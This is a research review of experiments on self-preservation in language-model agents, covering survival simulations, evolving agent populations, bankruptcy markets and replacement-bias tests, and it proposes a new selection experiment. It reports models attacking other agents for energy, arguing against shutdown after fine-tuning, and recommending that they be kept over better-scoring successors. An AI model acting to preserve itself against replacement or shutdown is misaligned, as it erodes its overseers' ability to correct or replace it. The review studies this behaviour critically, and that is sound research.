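Since 2025, researchers have measured what AI agents do when they can starve, go bankrupt or be replaced by a newer model. An agent here is a language model, such as GPT or Claude, that a program repeatedly prompts for its next action. Some agents acted to keep themselves running, and there are at least four possible reasons.

A model that acts to preserve itself may be imitating human writing, in which people usually want to stay alive. It may need to keep running to finish its task, which is the goal-based argument on a small scale. Its instructions may be unclear about what to do when its survival is at stake. Or selection may have favored agents that last.

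Researchers can test several explanations for self-preservation in language-model agents. If the behavior comes from imitation, it should change with the wording of the prompt. If it serves a task, it should disappear when survival does not help the task. If it comes from confusion about priorities, it should disappear when the instructions state them. To attribute it to selection, researchers would need to show that agents inherit differences that affect how many copies they leave.

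### Agents that must gather energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Masumori and Ikegami placed agents on a 30-by-30 grid modeled on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of simple agents that compete for resources. An agent used 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay still, and 150 to reproduce. It gained 50 by reaching a food source and died if it ran out of energy. Agents could also send messages, share energy, or kill a neighbor and take its energy. Masumori and Ikegami did not tell the agents to survive, but they stated in the prompt that agents would die without energy and could "attack and kill" others.

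When food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and the population grew exponentially. The researchers then put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. In a separate test, they told a lone agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps, which meant crossing a poison zone that would soon kill it. The table gives the percentages of trials in which agents attacked, shared, or carried out the treasure task. For the columns marked "game", the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt.

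| Model | Attacked | Attacked ("game") | Shared | Shared ("game") | Carried out the poison task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 17 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 100 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
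| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 83 |

Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, so there were probably only six trials per condition. GPT-4o's attacks would then have fallen from five to one when the prompt mentioned a game. If mentioning a game made no difference and six of the 12 trials were going to contain attacks anyway, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 8 percent of the time. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are also uncertain, because the paper's text contradicts its table about which wording stopped the attacks.

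Masumori and Ikegami interpret GPT-4o's drop in attacks as a sign that its attacks under the original wording reflected a real survival instinct. Imitation explains the drop at least as well, since a story about a game usually continues differently from a story about starvation. Masumori and Ikegami also report that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in these trials.

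The treasure task is harder to interpret. When the path was safe, every model except GPT-4o-mini carried out the task in all trials, and GPT-4o-mini did so in half, so the poison did deter several models. But the instructions did not state whether the treasure was worth dying for, and an agent that dies on the way collects nothing. The three models that always went ahead despite the poison averaged 6.7 for progress, compared with 12.7 to 14 when the path was safe, so they may have died before reaching the treasure. In that case, turning back did not reduce the chance of success.

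Masumori and Ikegami's simulation included reproduction but no selection for survival. All agents in a trial had the same system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives first), and the paper describes no trait that varied among parents and passed to their offspring. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the agents' self-preserving behavior to training on human text, which contains survival strategies that evolution refined in people.

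*OpenLife* (2026) describes agents that use energy from a limited budget each time they call a language model and count as dead when it runs out. The agents responded by saving energy, waiting and changing strategy. Since an agent can do nothing once its budget is gone, these responses may only have been ways to continue its other activities. The researchers also did not hide from the agents that the project was an experiment in artificial life, which may have encouraged them to act the part.

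Two other results support the imitation explanation. In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025), longer prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, and prompts that constrained the model reduced it in most. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models on example answers that argued for the model's continued operation. The models then argued against shutdown or replacement in new situations, most strongly when the examples gave explicit first-person reasons for continuing. This training did not select models for survival, so imitation alone can produce the behavior.

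### Populations that pass on their strategies

Other researchers have run populations of agents through generations, mostly to study cooperation. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had 12 agents play a game in which one agent gives away some of its resources and another receives twice that amount. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents continued to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' short written strategies and wrote their own versions.

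In Vallinder and Hughes's experiments, cooperation rose over 10 generations among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only in three of five runs. It fell in all five runs with GPT-4o and changed little on average with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Strategies varied and new agents inherited them, so selection could act on them. But the prompt told agents to collect as many resources as possible and said that the best-performing half would survive, so agents could plan for the selection. New Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read. Vallinder and Hughes therefore could not rule out that cooperation rose partly because the model tends to make strategies more generous when it rewrites them.

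Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each chose one of three models and told it to be either collective or selfish. The models had written their strategies in advance as short programs. Users played shared-resource games in groups, then tended to copy the choices of users who had earned more. The choice of model and attitude therefore spread from user to user, and no agent died.

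In groups of 64, selfish attitudes took over in all three games, and collective ones fell to between 9 and 19 percent. In groups of four, collective attitudes ended at 40 percent in a game about contributing to a public good, 56 percent in one about harvesting a shared resource, and 18 percent in one about preventing a disaster. Willis and colleagues think group selection probably sustained cooperation in the first two. In the Price equation, group selection requires differences between groups, and small groups differ more. If half of all users are collective, their share typically varies by about 25 percentage points between random groups of four and by about 6 between groups of 64.

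The evidence for group selection is weak, however. Mutation switched attitudes equally often in both directions, so without selection, collective users would average 50 percent, which is close to the results of 40 and 56 percent. The copying rule also left a lot to chance, since a user copied an equally successful user half the time. The results for small groups may mainly reflect weak selection against cooperation.

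*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier simulations with ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in which cooperative strategies usually dominated in a repeated two-player game. Researchers measured cooperation in all of these experiments, so the results are more relevant to altruism than to self-preservation. However, agents in the donation game could earn a place in the next generation by finishing in the richer half.

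### Selection without the agents' knowledge

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ruled out planning. They ran populations of 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, that differed only in their system prompts. Each agent started with 1,000 units. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered an arithmetic question and earned 100 units. If an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt the model wrote by revising that of one of the five most profitable survivors.

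In one market, each wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80 percent of the time to break even. In another, wrong answers were free, but each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost 1 unit. An agent that used 310 tokens, about the average at the start, went bankrupt in the fifth round. In a third condition, the program replaced two randomly chosen agents per round with copies of randomly chosen parents. The table shows the averages over 10 runs.

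| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

The agents never learned the rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so selection best explains the fall in token use, especially since token use rose in the condition without selection. The evolved prompts contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory." Short answers lowered an agent's risk of removal, so they fit the definition of self-preservation, although no agent could know that it was at risk. Accuracy collapsed as a side effect because the model needs to write out its working to get the sums right.

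The condition without selection serves the same purpose as the no-effect control in Avida. Accuracy also rose without selection, although not by a statistically significant amount. Without this control, the researchers might have attributed the whole rise to 94 percent in the first market to selection.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes tiny language models that reproduce. Each model outputs a program that trains a new model to output the same program. The program serves as the model's genome, and errors in it are mutations. In a population of 100, every model received the same computing budget for training and producing offspring. Over 16 generations, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 percent.

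In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents by how little they trained, without counting their viable offspring. A mutant that barely trained filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. These populations had heritable variation and selection, but each model lasted only one generation and could do nothing to last longer.

Language-model agents can also pass on text without a program that copies prompts. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents with limited energy and lifespans leave written records that later agents use and modify. The records form branching lineages while the models' weights stay fixed. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) argues that the conventions and shared stories around the agents are what evolves in such groups.

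### Choosing between itself and a successor

A different test measures whether a model favors its own continuation over that of another model. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 23 models the test scores of two systems and asked whether the new system should replace the old one. The new system's average score was higher by up to 5 percentage points. Each model judged the same scores twice, once in the role of the old system and once in the role of the new one.

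The researchers counted how often a model chose to keep the old system when playing that system but to replace it when playing the new one. The rate ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4 Fast, and exceeded 40 percent for 13 of the 23 models.

Unclear instructions explain part of this, because the prompt gave the model a role without specifying whether to defend that role or judge fairly. One version of Qwen3-30B reversed itself 77 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent when instructed to put the company's interests above its own and 32 percent when instructed to accept replacement. Migliarini and colleagues mention a similar dispute over tests in which agents appeared to resist shutdown. Critics attributed that behavior to conflicting instructions.

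The researchers also asked models to judge the two systems without playing either. These judgments mostly matched the ones models made as the new system, which suggests that the bias came mainly from playing the old system. But when the difference in scores was small, the neutral judges also often kept the old system. About half of the scenarios had differences below 2 points, and in those, some of the reversals probably came from models overselling the new system when they played it.

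Models were more willing to be replaced by a system described as a modified version of themselves. With that description, the self-preservation rate fell from 77 to 68 percent for one version of Qwen3-30B and from 33 to 17 percent for the version that reasons at length. The second drop may be noise, since that model's starting rate varied by about 15 points between runs. In a separate test, models judged real systems identified by name. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89 percent of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by almost any rival, including some with lower scores.

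Gemini's pattern of giving way to its successor but protecting its line is what we would expect from selection among model lines. The model could also have learned company loyalty from human writing, where it is common, or developers may have trained it in deliberately. Migliarini and colleagues state that their data cannot separate these last two explanations. Their test had no copying or inheritance, so any selection would have had to happen earlier, when developers decided which models to build on. Rates can change a lot between versions, from 20 percent for GPT-5.1 to 61 percent for GPT-5.2, but two versions are too few to show a trend.

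### Which studies contain selection

Four of these experiments contain both heritable variation and selection. Agents could knowingly improve their chances of survival in only one of the four, and their prompt described how selection worked.

| Study | What copies inherit | Heritable variation and selection | Could agents affect their own survival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masumori and Ikegami | The same prompt for all agents | No | Yes |
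| Vallinder and Hughes | Strategies that new agents rewrite | Yes | Yes, by collecting more resources |
| Willis and colleagues | A choice of model and attitude | Yes | No, users only changed their choices |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | A rewritten system prompt | Yes | Yes, but without knowing it |
| Hintze | A program, with copying errors | Yes | No |
| Migliarini and colleagues | Nothing | No | Only by recommending that they stay in use |

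### The missing experiment

None of these studies let an agent end its own run for the benefit of its copies. The market experiment comes closest, but the agents that stayed solvent were also the ones that became parents, so it cannot show what selection does when survival and copying conflict.

An experimenter could adapt it by putting agents into groups of five, each founded from one prompt, and giving every agent an extra tool with an uninformative name. An agent that used the tool would have a 5 percent chance of stopping permanently, as in Avida. If it stopped, its groupmates would receive a larger budget and make more copies of themselves. New groups would draw their founders from the whole population, so that relatives do not compete for the same places. Some of the starting prompts would have to mention the tool, because selection needs variation in how often agents use it.

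If an agent gives up one expected copy by stopping, and each of its four groupmates gains half a copy, the cost c is 1 and the benefit b is 2. Hamilton's rule then predicts that use of the tool will spread if relatedness is above 0.5. Relatedness should be well above 0.5 in groups that grow from one prompt. The experiment would compare four conditions.

| Condition | Effect of stopping | What selection predicts |
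|---|---|---|
| Help for copies | Groupmates gain | Use of the tool spreads |
| No benefit | No agent gains | Use of the tool declines |
| Help for strangers | Randomly chosen agents gain | Use of the tool declines |
| No selection | Groupmates gain a budget that does not affect copying | Any change comes from how the model rewrites prompts |

The tool's description would be the same in all four conditions, and agents would not learn what it does for others. Imitation, the assigned task and unclear instructions would then affect every condition equally, so a lasting difference between the first two would have to come from selection. Another version could tell agents that stopping helps their copies. If they used the tool more from the first round, before selection had acted, the extra use would show how much they drew on human stories about sacrifice.

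A second tool could test self-preservation directly by letting an agent extend its own run in a way that harms its groupmates. Selection should favor using this tool if the groupmates are unrelated to the agent, and disfavor it if they are copies of the agent that lose more than it gains.

The main obstacle is running the experiment for enough generations. In the market where tokens cost money, the program replaced about two agents per round, or about 50 in a whole run, only two and a half times the population. The suicide experiments in Avida ran for about 2,000 generations. Willis and colleagues reached the same number because each model wrote its strategies as programs once and the simulation then ran without it. That method would make this experiment feasible, but it would test the strategies that models write, not the decisions they make while running. A researcher could use it to find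 the conditions under which the tool spreads, then run a shorter experiment there with live models.
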